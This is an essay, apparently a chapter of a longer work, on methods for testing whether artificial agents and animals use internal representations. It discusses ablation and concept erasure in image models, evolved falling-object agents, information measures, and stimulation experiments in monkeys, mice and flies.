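Ablation, in which the experimenter removes a state and sees whether the agent gets worse, is less simple than it seems because it is not always clear what counts as removing a state. In the two-unit agent, a researcher might "remove" unit M by setting it to 0. But M is also 0 for a large block, so the agent would avoid every block and get half of its trials right. The researcher would conclude that the agent had lost all information about size, when it was in fact treating every block as large. Pierucci and colleagues warn more generally that zero does not automatically mean a representation is absent, and that an ablation needs to replace the state with a justified reference state.

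A null result is just as hard to interpret. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, showed five image models pictures from 18 classes with made-up names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined a shape, a layout and a type of outline, and a dax differed from a blick in having ovals instead of rectangles. Without changing the picture, they removed one of these features from the model's internal state by erasing the direction along which a linear classifier can distinguish the feature's values. Probes could then barely detect the removed feature but could still read the others. Yet in all five models, a classifier that named the picture from the same altered state chose a class with the correct value of the removed feature far more often than chance.

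Lovering and Pavlick count this as a failed test, but they could not determine why it failed. The models might name a dax without relying on a separate representation of "oval", for instance because they also represent the whole combination as a unit. Or the erasure might have missed some of the information, since it removes only what a linear classifier can find. Erasing more directions made the naming worse for every feature, including those the researchers meant to keep.

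Replacing "oval" with "rectangle" would not have removed this ambiguity if the models had gone on saying "dax". But the predicted result, in which the model calls the picture a "blick", would have been much stronger evidence. A confused model that guessed evenly among the 18 names would say "blick" one time in 18. If the representational account predicts "blick" on 90% of trials, each "blick" favours it over confusion by 0.9 ÷ (1/18), or about 16 to 1. A fall in accuracy is much weaker evidence, because almost any damage to the model will cause some errors.

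This is why a specific wrong action is stronger evidence than impaired performance, and why the falling-block task especially needs its controls. The agent in that task has only two sensible actions, moving towards the block or away from it, so the specific mistake is the only one available, and a confused agent will make it often. In the adding task, by contrast, three digits can add up to any of 28 totals, so a damaged network would seldom arrive at 12 by accident.

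Lovering and Pavlick's other results show that an overall error rate can be misleading. At each layer, they trained one classifier to name the class directly, and they also worked out the name jointly implied by separate probes for shape, layout and outline. In most of the models, the two methods were wrong about equally often, as expected if the names depended on the features that the probes read. But in all layers except the last, the methods mostly made different mistakes on individual pictures, with one possible exception among the models. The researchers treat this as inconclusive, since two classifiers that are both guessing will disagree even if they rely on the same poor information. Still, the error rates alone would have made the link between the names and the features seem much better supported than it was.

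### Swapping the real object

An experimenter could also leave the agent's internals alone and replace the large block with a small one. Lovering and Pavlick did something similar in another of their tests, using sets of pictures that differed only in the chosen feature and its direct consequences. The models named about 98% of the pictures correctly. This shows that the feature affects what the models do, but not which internal state is responsible, because a new object changes every internal state that depends on it. In the two-unit agent, a small block sets both M and C to 1, so the agent's approach is not evidence for one over the other.

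The wrong-object test still needs object swaps, because they supply the denominator of the transfer score and show what behaviour suited to x′ looks like.

The experimenter can also leave the agent's internal units alone and swap the object when the agent cannot notice. In the falling-block task, the experimenter could wait until the two sizes look the same to the sensors and then replace the small block with a large one. The agent would then be in its "small" state with a large block overhead. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) uses such swaps with simulated agents, whose behaviour a second network learns to predict. When two objects changed places outside an agent's field of view, the agent could keep acting on a false belief about where they were. Agents that saw less of their surroundings were more likely to report such false beliefs.

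A hidden swap avoids the risk of damage from the intervention, and it shows that something in the agent still corresponds to the old object. But it puts the whole agent into the wrong state, so it can't separate M from C any better than an ordinary swap can.

### Inferring beliefs from behaviour alone

Yetman argues that behaviour can never settle whether an agent has a representation, even though people routinely attribute beliefs to each other without examining anyone's brain. In his example, Maha is driving home when her partner asks her to pick up the children from school, which she has never done from where she is. If she arrives home with them, she may have used a map, on her phone or in her head, but she may also have tried every possible route or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. If she arrives without them, she may still have a map, since it could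 be inaccurate or roadworks could have blocked every road. A wrong-object test would be more informative. If someone altered her map so that the school appeared on another street, and she drove to that street, it would be hard to deny that she was using the map.

The difficulty extends to what the agent believes and wants. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* asked people to explain a simulated agent's choice of where to eat. They suggested that the agent did not know a certain doughnut shop was open, that it falsely believed a noodle shop was open, or that it preferred a different doughnut shop, all of which fit the same walk. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) raises the same problem for agents built on language models, where helping another agent could reflect altruism, an expectation of help in return or an attempt to build a coalition.

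Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, formalize the point mathematically. They assume that an agent has a causal model of the world and always chooses what is best according to it, and that the model is correct about the effects of each decision in the environment where they observe the agent. They then ask what an observer can infer about the agent's choices in a new environment.

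Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. Among the patients it has seen, treatment 1 works for 60% and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI prefers treatment 1. Now some patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on every probability in the original environment and disagree about these new patients:

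| | Treatment 0 works | Treatment 1 works | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Second model | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

The AI could be using either model, since both would have produced the same past behaviour. An observer can still infer that, in the AI's view, the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 for the new patients lies between −0.4 and +0.8, whereas behaviour alone could have left it anywhere between −1 and +1. Since the narrower range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either choice.

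Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision under an intervention like this one. Ruling one out tends to be easier if the situation the intervention creates was already common in the original environment. Watching the agent in several environments also helps, because each one excludes some of the possible models. But if the agent knows only that something about a variable has changed, without knowing how, an observer can't rule out any decision from any record of the agent's past behaviour.

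Inferring beliefs from behaviour can still be useful despite these results. If an observer wants to predict what an agent will do and has seen it in enough similar situations, the remaining range may be narrow enough. It is also often the only method available, since most observers have no access to an agent's internal states. The wrong-object test needs that access, but it answers a question that behavioural data cannot settle even in the best case. For Bellot and colleagues, a belief is a statement derived from a model that tracks the agent's behaviour, whatever the agent's architecture. Two agents could therefore have all the same beliefs in this sense even if one's movements depend on M and the other's depend on C.

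## Simulated agents that catch or avoid falling objects

The invented agent has a unit for the block's size because its equations include one. An evolved agent's network comes from many random changes, of which a computer kept those that improved performance, so nobody knows in advance what its neurons do. But a researcher can record or change any value inside the agent at any moment, and so can look for representations without relying on behaviour alone.

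### Beer's circle-catching agent

Beer, in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), analysed a simulated agent that catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. It is a disc 30 units across that slides left and right along the floor. Seven rays fan out above it, and each ray that meets an object produces a signal, which is stronger the closer the object is. Seven sensory neurons, one for each ray, feed five interneurons, which connect to each other and to two motor neurons. The state s of each neuron changes continuously:

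τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ

Here wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, gⱼ and θⱼ determine how readily neuron j responds, σ is an S-shaped function that keeps its output between 0 and 1, and Iᵢ is any input from a ray. The time constant τᵢ determines how slowly neuron i reacts. Because every neuron lags behind its inputs, the network's activity depends on what the agent has recently seen as well as what it sees now.

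Simulated evolution set these values. The program scored each network only on how close the agent ended up to circles and how far from diamonds. The best agent scored about 97% on 10,000 random trials. It first centres any object in its view and then sweeps back and forth beneath it. If the object is a circle, the sweeps shrink until the agent comes to rest, and if it is a diamond, the agent pauses during an early sweep and then moves away.

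Beer tested the agent on altered shapes and found that it responds mainly to width. The circles are 30 units wide, and the diamonds, which have 30-unit sides, are about 42.4 units wide. The agent switches from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33 units, whatever the shape. Adding a single corner to the left or right of a circle makes the agent avoid it, but a corner pointing down at the agent makes very little difference.

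He also switched the object partway through its fall, turning a circle into a diamond or a diamond into a circle. An agent facing a circle was uncommitted while it first centred the object. During the first sweep it was mostly committed, meaning that it would go on to catch the diamond that replaced the circle. It was uncommitted again during later sweeps, except when it reversed direction, and was largely committed by the last reversal. This pattern is less orderly than it would be if the agent made one decision and stored it, in which case early switches would change its behaviour and later ones would not. With diamonds the pattern was less clear, but the agent was fairly committed to avoidance by the time it paused. Beer concludes that it makes little sense to speak of a decision before the agent has almost finished carrying it out.

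A committed agent in this experiment treats the diamond in view as a circle. This looks like a positive result in a wrong-object test, but the agent's position, its motion or the state of its interneurons could explain it, because the switch preserves all three. Position strongly affects this agent's behaviour. When Beer held objects still 75 units above it, the agent centred circles and avoided diamonds, but at 50 units it did the reverse. An agent already close beneath a circle may therefore catch the diamond that replaces it only because of where the diamond is.

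### An explanation without stored shapes

To explain the behaviour, Beer worked out, for every point in the agent's view, how fast the agent would eventually move if an object stayed there. On the resulting map, objects in some regions draw the agent towards them, objects in others drive it away, and there is a central region where the agent comes to rest. The lag in the agent's neurons makes it overshoot, which produces the sweeps. Under a circle, it eventually slows down enough to stop in the central region. A wider object enlarges the regions that drive the agent away, and these usually push it off before it can settle.

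Switching the object partway through the fall replaces one map with the other. The effect depends on where the object is and what state the network is in at that moment, so an agent can become committed to a response and later lose that commitment.

From this explanation, Beer also predicted that the agent would catch some objects even wider than the diamonds, because at certain widths its sweeps should again end in the central region. When he tried larger diamonds, catches rose again at widths of about 48 to 54 units, and once more from about 59 units upwards. An agent that measured width and avoided everything above a limit would not behave this way.

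Beer uses these results to question whether the agent represents anything. He points out that any internal state that changes slowly enough can let an agent do more than react to its current surroundings, which is what a representation is supposed to do. A warm kettle and a cold one respond differently to the same flame because of what happened to them earlier, but few people would say that the kettle represents its past. So having an internal state is not enough for representation, although some of the agent's states may still be representations.

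Beer also looked for parts of the network that match the terms people use to describe the task, such as "circle", "corner" or "decision", and found none. The interneurons are active several times in a fall, with both shapes, and he reports no evidence that any combination of them stands for width. Evolved networks can have parts with a recognisable job, such as the opponent processes, which work against each other, that Ward and Ward (2008) found in a simulated visual agent's network in *Opponent Process Control in Linked, Dynamical Agents*. But a part can have a job without standing for an object. It is also possible for a pattern of activity to stand for a width when no single neuron does. A more direct test would have been to give the interneurons the pattern they have for a diamond while a circle was falling, but Beer did not do this.

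One of Beer's interventions did produce the behaviour for the wrong object. Near the end of a circle's fall, interneuron 12 normally becomes active and shuts down interneuron 9, which has been driving the agent's sweep. Beer predicted that if he cut the connection between them at that moment, the sweep would continue and the agent would miss the circle. It did miss, and then it avoided the circle much as it would a diamond. His explanation is that the agent overshot into a region where the circle drove it away, which involves no state for diamonds. The avoidance also came one sweep later than it does with a diamond, which a researcher who scored only catches and misses would overlook.

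Beer argues more generally that a particular mistake caused by disturbing one element is at best evidence that the element has a "dynamical role". That is right about the cut connection, but cutting it does not put the agent into the state it is normally in when a diamond falls, so the example does not settle what imposing that state would show.

Beer admits that his task may not be very representation-hungry, since the object is always in view. Mirolli (2012), in *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents*, followed Beer's approach and looked for internal states that stand in for something. He found none in a first categorisation task, but agents with no internal states at all could also do that task well. When he made the task more representation-hungry, the agents' internal states did qualify as representations. So an evolved agent may lack representations because its task doesn't require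 them, and we can learn little from Beer's agent about agents with harder tasks.

### Measuring representation by correlation

Marstaller and colleagues chose a task that requires memory. Blocks two or four cells wide fall diagonally through a grid of 20 by 20 cells, and an agent must catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. The agent has four sensors with a blind spot in the middle, so most of its readings could come from a block of either size. It has to compare readings from at least two moments to tell how large a block is and where it will land.

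To measure how much such an agent represents, they use the quantity

R = I(E;M|S) = I(E;M) − I(E;M;S)

E describes the world, M describes the agent's hidden and output units, and S describes its sensors. The last term is the information that all three share. In this study, E consists of four binary facts: whether any sensor detects the block, whether the block is to the agent's left or right, whether it is large or small, and which way it is moving.

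Conditioning on S removes any information about the world that the current sensor reading already provides, so R is 0 for the relay unit in the reactive agent. R is also 0 for unit M in the invented agent early in the object's fall, when the sensors still respond differently to the two sizes. R rises to 1 bit as soon as the sensors respond the same way to both sizes, although M has not changed. R therefore leaves out a state that guides behaviour while its object is in view, even if that state could guide the same behaviour without the view.

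Conditioning can also increase the amount of information. Suppose that a block moves one cell left or right around a ring of three cells, with every starting cell and both directions equally likely. The agent remembers the block's previous cell, and its sensors register the present one. Neither cell alone indicates the direction of movement, so I(E;M) is 0, but the two together determine it, so R is 1 bit. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018) note in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* that the shared term is mostly negative, so this happens in practice. R therefore counts memories that are informative only in combination with what the agent senses now.

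Marstaller and colleagues evolved artificial neural networks and "Markov brains", in which logic gates connect units that are either on or off. They did 200 runs of 10,000 generations for each kind of network, and tested each agent on all 80 combinations of starting position, size and direction. Eighteen of the 200 Markov brain runs produced a perfect agent, while the best neural networks got 77 of the 80 trials right.

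Among the Markov brains at the end of evolution, those with a higher R tended to perform better, with a rank correlation of 0.55. For the neural networks, the correlation was −0.10, which was not statistically significant. Marstaller and colleagues suggest that the neural networks formed memories less readily because their units can compute only a restricted kind of function. The measurement may also have contributed to the difference, because the researchers reduced each hidden unit's continuous value to 0 or 1 to calculate R, which lost any information in the finer differences. They argue that such a reduction introduces no bias, but their argument is exact only when the divisions are very fine.

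A correlation of 0.55 suggests that information about the world matters for this task. It doesn't show that the agents use the information R measures, since R is a full bit for the idle copy C. It also doesn't show the direction of causation. The agent's movements affect whether the block is to its left or right, which is one of the four facts in E, so good steering could raise R, just as a higher R could improve steering.

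Marstaller and colleagues offer some evidence that the agents use their internal states. They measured how well the sensor reading at one step predicts the agent's movement at the next. As the Markov brains evolved, this prediction became worse, although the movements remained about as varied. Something other than the latest reading must have increasingly guided the agents, probably their internal states. But this evidence concerns the internal states as a whole. An agent could store the block's size in units that have no effect on its movement, and steer by a memory of its own last movement.

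They also describe forcing a single unit's input to 0 or 1 to see whether the agent's performance changes. They use this intervention to identify inert units, and it would expose C. But a unit can affect performance for many reasons, and they did not check whether an agent given the "small" value under a large block would try to catch the block.

Hintze and colleagues found that R changes only slightly during evolution in recurrent neural networks, which feed their hidden values back in at every step. They say this is probably because these networks hold some information about the world by design but must evolve to use it. If so, R barely reflects the change that matters most for performance. They also found that recurrent networks spread information about size, position and direction over many units, while Markov brains keep it in fewer places. This would make a wrong-object test harder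 in a recurrent network, because the units an experimenter would change to alter the block's size also carry its position and direction.

### Fitzpatrick's kicks

Fitzpatrick, in *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, went further and disturbed individual neurons. He was trying to answer a question from an earlier paper by Beer, which asked whether circle-catching agents contain "circle" and "diamond" detectors. Fitzpatrick evolved his own agent to that paper's specifications, again with seven sensors and five interneurons.

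He first tested the agent's behaviour by changing the object's shape in mid-fall. The agent responded to the new shape only if the change came early enough, even when it had the object in full view. Unlike Beer's agent, which wavered, this one seems to have had a single, limited period in which the object's shape affected what it did.

Beer had speculated that such agents might distinguish "smooth" objects from "pointy" ones. Fitzpatrick found that his agent used width, or something very closely correlated with it. It treated a circle 42.4 units wide as a diamond and a diamond shrunk to 30 units wide as a circle. Every agent he evolved for this task relied on width in some way. He also tried to evolve agents that could distinguish circles from diamonds of the same width, but even the best was not very reliable.

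Next he looked for the sensors that mattered. The results of blinding them one at a time were hard to interpret, because a blind sensor also interferes with the agent's approach to the object and with the final catch. He therefore made one sensor respond as if to the opposite shape, while the others kept responding to the real object. This is much like a wrong-object test on the sensors. It changes a sensor's activity only where the shape makes a difference, so the rest of the agent's behaviour stays intact.

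Only two of the seven sensors had a significant effect. Their active periods were separated by a gap when the object was a circle and overlapped when it was a diamond. By varying the gap artificially, Fitzpatrick could produce anything from full attraction to full repulsion. He could therefore say fairly precisely which sensor activity the agent was responding to.

The interneurons were harder to interpret. Early in the fall, interneuron 2 had slightly different levels for the two shapes. These levels correlated with width, but so did those of all the other interneurons. Large differences appeared only later, and Fitzpatrick showed that they resulted from the agent's distance from the object and did not cause it. Correlations alone therefore gave no reason to prefer one interneuron to another.

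He then gave single interneurons a "kick", a small, brief change in activity, at various times while a diamond was falling. When the object started on the agent's right, kicks to three of the five interneurons had little effect at any time. Kicks to interneurons 2 and 5 usually had little effect either, but between about steps 50 and 100 they could make the agent catch the diamond as if it were a circle. Changing the object's shape made a difference during roughly the same period. When the object started on the left, interneurons 1 and 4 were the sensitive ones instead, as one would expect in a network whose two halves are mirror images.

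Fitzpatrick accepts that the state of these neurons at this time resembles a representation, because it correlates with something in the world and clearly affects what the agent does. But he thinks it more sensible to "call a bifurcation a bifurcation", meaning a point where the agent's behaviour splits into catching or running away.

One of his reasons is that a representation has to be a representation for someone or something. In another of his agents, one neuron's activity was high for diamonds and low for circles. Even there, he says, one would have to identify what in the agent uses the neuron as a representation, without introducing an inner observer whose own workings would need explaining. However, a part of the agent can use a representation without being an observer. In the invented agent, the motors use M just by moving the agent according to M's value.

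He also objects that the supposed representation lasts only a short time, occurs at times that depend on the distance to the object, and moves to other neurons when the object is on the other side. These facts rule out a permanent "width neuron", but a representation doesn't have to be permanent or stay in the same neurons. M carries information about the present block's size only from the early reading until the block lands, and a computer can keep a number in different parts of its memory on different occasions.

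A more serious problem is that Fitzpatrick found no pattern across the interneurons that stood for shape except, in a weak sense, the agent's entire state. He searched using several methods that summarise many values with a few. Such methods often keep the largest differences and discard small ones, and the differences between circles and diamonds were small during the sensitive period. The methods could therefore have missed a pattern that mattered, but that possibility does not show that one existed.

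### Pushing the agent across a boundary

A kick is cruder than imposing the state recorded for the other object. Fitzpatrick changed one neuron at a time, and he does not specify the size or direction of the change. So although the kicked agent acted as if the diamond were a circle, it may have been in a state that it never has for a circle or any other object.

A sceptic could still reply in the spirit of Beer's remark about dynamical roles. The agent can settle into either catching or fleeing, and when it is near the boundary between the two, a small change to a neuron's state can switch it from one to the other, whether or not that neuron represents anything.

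A simple model shows how this could work. Let z be a quantity that changes according to

dz/dt = z − z³

If z is above 0, it moves towards 1 and the agent catches the object. If z is below 0, it moves towards −1 and the agent flees. Suppose a circle leaves z at 0.1 and a diamond leaves it at −0.1. A kick of 0.2 then takes z from −0.1 to 0.1, and the agent catches the diamond. Without the kick, z falls to about −0.9 after three units of time. The same kick at that point raises z only to −0.7, and it returns to −1. The model therefore has a sensitive period, much like Fitzpatrick's agent.

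Now add a quantity w, which is normally 0 and has nothing to do with the object:

dz/dt = z − z³ + w

A brief pulse in w can also push z across the boundary and make the agent catch the diamond. The pulse would then have the same effect as in Fitzpatrick's experiment, even though w doesn't represent the object's width.

Fitzpatrick's result was quite specific, which is evidence that the kicks didn't merely damage the network. An agent has to keep steering to catch a falling object, so a badly disrupted one would seldom end up underneath it. But this isn't evidence against the sceptic's account, in which the kick moves the agent across the boundary and the intact network then does the steering. That account also explains the timing, since the agent is close to the boundary only for a while. It can explain the difference between the neurons too, because a push on some of them would move the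 agent towards the boundary, while a push on others would move it in a direction that makes no difference. The kicks therefore aren't evidence for the representational account over the sceptic's.

The sceptic would be wrong to treat the boundary itself as evidence against representation. In the model, z depends on the object's width and determines whether the agent catches it. If someone built unit M out of electronic parts, it too would have two stable values with a boundary between them, and setting it to 1 would mean pushing it across that boundary. The same event can be both a bifurcation and a change in a representation. The difference between z and w is that the object's width normally affects z but not w.

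Unlike w, the levels of interneurons 2 and 5 vary with width. This natural variation may or may not be large enough to do what the kicks did. Suppose the level of interneuron 2 is normally 0.3 higher for a circle than for a diamond. If raising it by 0.3 makes the agent catch a diamond, then the difference that width makes to this neuron is enough to change the agent's behaviour. If it takes a kick of 2, the experiment shows only that the neuron can influence the outcome when pushed far outside its usual range.

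Copying in a recorded state would avoid this problem, since the change would have a natural size and direction. An experimenter could let a diamond fall and, at step 75, set interneurons 2 and 5 to the levels they had at step 75 when a circle fell from the same starting point. If the agent then caught the diamond, and changes of equal size in random directions seldom made it do so, it would be hard to dismiss the catch as the effect of an unnatural change.

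Varying width would also allow a finer test than comparing two shapes. The experimenter could record the state for objects of many widths between 30 and 42.4 units and impose each state while a diamond is falling. If these states guide the agent by representing width, the agent should catch the diamond when the imposed state comes from an object narrow enough to catch and flee when it comes from a wider one, switching at about the same width as it does with real objects. If the two neurons merely happen to be able to push the agent across a boundary, there is no particular reason to expect this match. Fitzpatrick found something similar at the sensors when he varied the gap, but neither he nor Beer tried this test on the interneurons.

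## Animals whose brain activity is set by stimulation

Nobody can copy a complete recorded state into a living brain, as an experimenter could with Beer's or Fitzpatrick's agents. In four experiments, researchers instead stimulated cells that are normally active for one object or situation while the animal was dealing with another:

| Animal | What is really happening | What the stimulated activity normally goes with | Predicted behaviour |
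|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey | Dots drift to the left | Dots drifting to the right | It reports motion to the right |
| Mouse | It is halfway along a track | Being where it gets sugar water | It licks for sugar water |
| Mouse | It gets a shock in box B | Being in box A | It later fears box A |
| Fly | It is walking on its chosen course | Facing a different way | It turns off that course |

### Monkeys judging the motion of dots

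In the middle temporal area (MT) of a monkey's visual cortex, more than 90% of the neurons respond selectively to the direction of motion, and each fires most for one direction. Neighbouring neurons prefer the same direction, so a weak current at one point mainly affects neurons that prefer that direction.

*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes an experiment that used this arrangement. Monkeys watched a patch of dots, some moving together and the rest at random. They then reported the shared direction by looking at one of two lights, and got a drink if they were right. The researchers chose sites where the neurons' preferred direction stayed the same over at least 150 micrometres of the electrode's path, and the shared motion was either in that direction or the opposite one. On half the trials, chosen at random, they passed a 10-microampere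 current through the electrode while the dots were visible.

The current had a statistically significant effect at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys. At 29 of those 30, it made the monkey choose the neurons' preferred direction more often. If the current had only disturbed the monkey's judgement, a bias in either direction would have been equally likely. The probability of at least 29 biases out of 30 going the predicted way would then have been

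(30 + 1) / 2³⁰ ≈ 1 in 35 million.

This treats the sites as independent, which may not be quite right for sites in the same monkey, but the result is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Newsome and colleagues expressed the current's effect as the change in the dots that would have shifted the monkey's choices by the same amount. At one site, the current was equivalent to having another 7.7% of the dots move together in the preferred direction, and at another site to 20.1%. Suppose 10% of the dots move against the preferred direction at the second site. Since −10 + 20.1 = 10.1, the monkey should respond as if about 10% were moving in the preferred direction, and so be wrong more often than right. If 30% move against it, the sum is −9.9, and the monkey should be right more often than wrong. The current adds to the evidence from the eyes without replacing it, so a transfer score for this experiment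 would depend on how strong the real motion was.

*Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of such experiments, suggests that a current combined with a real image may produce a more natural pattern of brain activity than a current alone.

The same researchers had also destroyed small parts of MT with a toxin. The monkeys then needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge the direction, but only in the half of the visual field that the damaged side serves. Newsome and colleagues point out that this doesn't show what the area contributes, since MT might only supply a general drive to another area that holds the direction signals. But stimulating MT pushed the monkeys' choices towards the preferred direction of the neurons near the electrode, which boosting a general drive would not do.

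A monkey choosing between two lights can make only one kind of mistake. *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment* describes a version of the task in which the monkey can report any direction. A confused monkey should scatter its answers across all directions, while one that follows the stimulated neurons should shift them towards a particular direction.

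### Mice licking in the wrong place

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place, called the cell's place field. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) studied these cells in mice whose heads were held still. The mice ran on a wheel to move through a two-metre virtual track. To earn sugar water, a mouse had to spend three seconds in a reward zone near the end of the track and lick at least three times there. If it licked more than ten times elsewhere, the trial ended in failure.

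The neurons carried genes that made them glow when active and fire when a laser hit them. In each session, the researchers recorded about 600 neurons while the mouse ran undisturbed, and identified the place cells whose fields covered more than half of the reward zone. Later in the session, the laser stimulated these cells for a second each time the mouse passed a point 105 cm along the track. On average, only about 15 of them responded. If the cells guide the mouse by representing the reward zone, the mouse should start licking about half a metre too early.

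The mice licked more at that point than they had before, in 12 sessions with 8 mice (p = 0.0098). The increase was larger when more of the targeted cells responded, although this relationship was only just significant. Licking did not increase when the researchers stimulated place cells for a zone near the start of the track, a larger number of cells with no place field, or no cells. The total number of cells stimulated, regardless of type, did not predict the change in licking.

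Stimulating the start-zone cells also changed behavior: the mice spent more time beyond the reward zone than before. A mouse that believed it was still near the start would run past the reward zone because it would expect the zone to be further ahead. In the sessions where the mice overran more often, they also licked less in the reward zone on the trials in which they ran past it. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the mice tracked their position partly by their own movement, and that the stimulation set this estimate back, which the scenery along the track did not fully correct. They arrived at this explanation after the fact, as their original hypothesis was only that a mouse would behave as it normally does in the stimulated cells' place fields. They propose testing the explanation on a longer track.

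### A fear of the wrong box

Stimulation can also change what an animal learns about an absent place, as Ramirez and colleagues showed in 2013 using contextual fear conditioning. In this procedure, described in *Revolutions in Neuroscience*, a mouse gets a foot shock in an unfamiliar cage and later freezes when returned to it.

*Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, an account from the same group, describes the experiment. While mice explored a harmless box A, the researchers genetically labelled the active cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, and made them responsive to light. The mice then got shocks in box B while light activated the cells labelled in box A. When the mice returned to box A, where they had never had a shock, they froze more than usual. They froze little in an unfamiliar box C, so they had not simply become afraid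 of boxes in general.

The mice were in box B when they were shocked, but the stimulation made their brains represent box A, and they learned to fear A. The imposed state did not completely replace the real one, though. *Role of Immediate-Early Genes in Synaptic Plasticity and Neuronal Ensembles* calls the result a "hybrid" memory and adds that it is unclear whether artificial activation involves the same content as natural recall.

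According to the review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, reactivating labelled cells in the dentate gyrus produced the false memory, but reactivating labelled cells in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, did not. The CA1 cells had also been active in box A, so reactivating cells that were active there is not always enough to produce the false memory. CA1 may still play a part in such memories, since Robinson and colleagues' place cells were in CA1. Ramirez and colleagues' method may have activated the CA1 cells in a way that the rest of the brain could not use.

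### Flies correcting a course they never left

Fruit flies can walk in the same direction for a long time. A ring of EPG neurons in the fly's brain works like a compass. One patch of the ring is active at any moment, and this "bump" of activity moves around it as the fly turns.

Green, Vijayan and colleagues (2019), in *A neural heading estimate is compared with an internal goal*, studied how flies use this compass. Rockefeller University's *Fruit flies find their way by setting navigational goals* describes the experiments. Tethered flies walked on a floating ball, surrounded by a display with one bright bar, and often kept the bar at the same angle for tens of minutes. When the researchers made the bar jump sideways, the flies slowed down and turned until the bar was back at the preferred angle. They turned harder when the bar had jumped further. These responses show how a fly behaves when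 its heading really has changed. When the researchers instead used stimulation to rotate the bump, the flies again slowed down, and turned by an amount that matched the rotation.

Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, moved the bump indirectly, through PEN1 neurons, which normally pass the fly's turning speed on to the compass. They gave these neurons a receptor for the chemical ATP, then puffed ATP onto them, which made the bump jump as if the fly had turned. A fly that steers by the bump should then turn to bring it back, and so leave its actual course. In 40% of trials, the fly made a turn that returned the bump to its original position. A neuron involved in steering often fired a burst just before the turn. Control flies got the same puff but lacked the genetic element needed to put the receptor in the PEN1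 neurons, and their bumps seldom jumped.

The 40% is hard to interpret on its own, because the bump also moves spontaneously and would sometimes return by chance. Over 53 trials in four flies, the average turn was in the direction that would undo the jump. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Rayshubskiy and colleagues measured the turn during the bump's return. The bump moves when the fly turns, so a return by the shorter route will usually coincide with a turn in the right direction, whatever caused the turn. Measuring turning over a fixed period after every jump, whether or not the bump returned, would be better. Green and colleagues' finding that the size of the turn matched the size of the rotation seems more persuasive.

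### Other effects of stimulation

Stimulating a brain usually affects cells other than the intended ones, unlike changing chosen units in a simulation. Newsome and colleagues estimate that their current directly activated neurons within about 85 micrometres of the electrode, and accept that it almost certainly reached neurons with other preferred directions in some experiments. But in one case, stimulating two sites only 250 micrometres apart with opposite preferences biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions, so the current must have acted mainly on the intended neurons.

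Robinson and colleagues could target individual cells, but their laser probably also activated some cells outside the layer they were recording. General excitation is unlikely to have caused the licking, because the control stimulation of non-place cells activated more cells and had no such effect.

Stimulation may make even the right cells fire in an unusual pattern. Robinson and colleagues used a laser to stimulate place cells in five groups, one after another, with the cells grouped by their location in the brain rather than by where along the track they normally fired. The responses were no stronger than natural ones, and on average they were weaker. Stimulating place cells, unlike stimulating non-place cells, also suppressed the activity of some other place cells, which may have helped the imposed position compete with the real one.

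Rayshubskiy and colleagues avoided part of this problem by acting on the neurons that feed the compass, so that the fly's own circuit formed the new bump. But the puff also gave the fly a false signal that it was turning, and the fly might have countered that signal by reflex, without using its compass. A reflex should follow the puff after a fairly constant delay, but they found that the delay between the bump's jump and the fly's turn varied.

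An animal may also feel the stimulation and treat it as a cue. Doing this would not have helped the monkeys earn a drink, because the current was equally common with both directions of motion. The researchers also stimulated neurons that respond to one part of the visual field while the dots were in another part. The effect became much smaller or disappeared, although a monkey that could feel the current would presumably have felt it then too. In the fear experiment, box A itself later made the mice freeze, so a sensation caused by the light can't easily explain their fear.

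If the stimulation is pleasant, an animal may seek more of it. Robinson and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which researchers stimulated a reward pathway whenever a particular place cell fired during sleep. After waking, the animals were more likely to visit that cell's place field. But the stimulation probably rewarded any simultaneous brain activity too, so the visits can't be attributed to the place cell alone. Robinson and colleagues stimulated hippocampal cells directly, though some of these might have signalled reward instead of place. Such reward cells are rare, and Robinson and colleagues estimate that they activated only one or two per session.

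Finally, an animal cannot be reset after each trial, so later trials test a somewhat different animal. As the trials went on, Robinson and colleagues' mice began slowing down before the stimulation point, as if they had learned to anticipate it. Many place fields later shifted towards the middle of the track, and the mice licked less in the real reward zone. But the extra licking at the stimulation point did not continue once the stimulation had stopped, so it was probably not just a new habit.

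### What the stimulated activity was about

The monkeys' choices suggest that the stimulated neurons provide evidence about motion in a particular direction in one part of the visual field. The neurons are unlikely to hold a command for an eye movement, because the eye movements that signalled the preferred direction varied widely between sites. But we can't tell from the choices whether the dots looked different to the monkeys or only their judgements changed.

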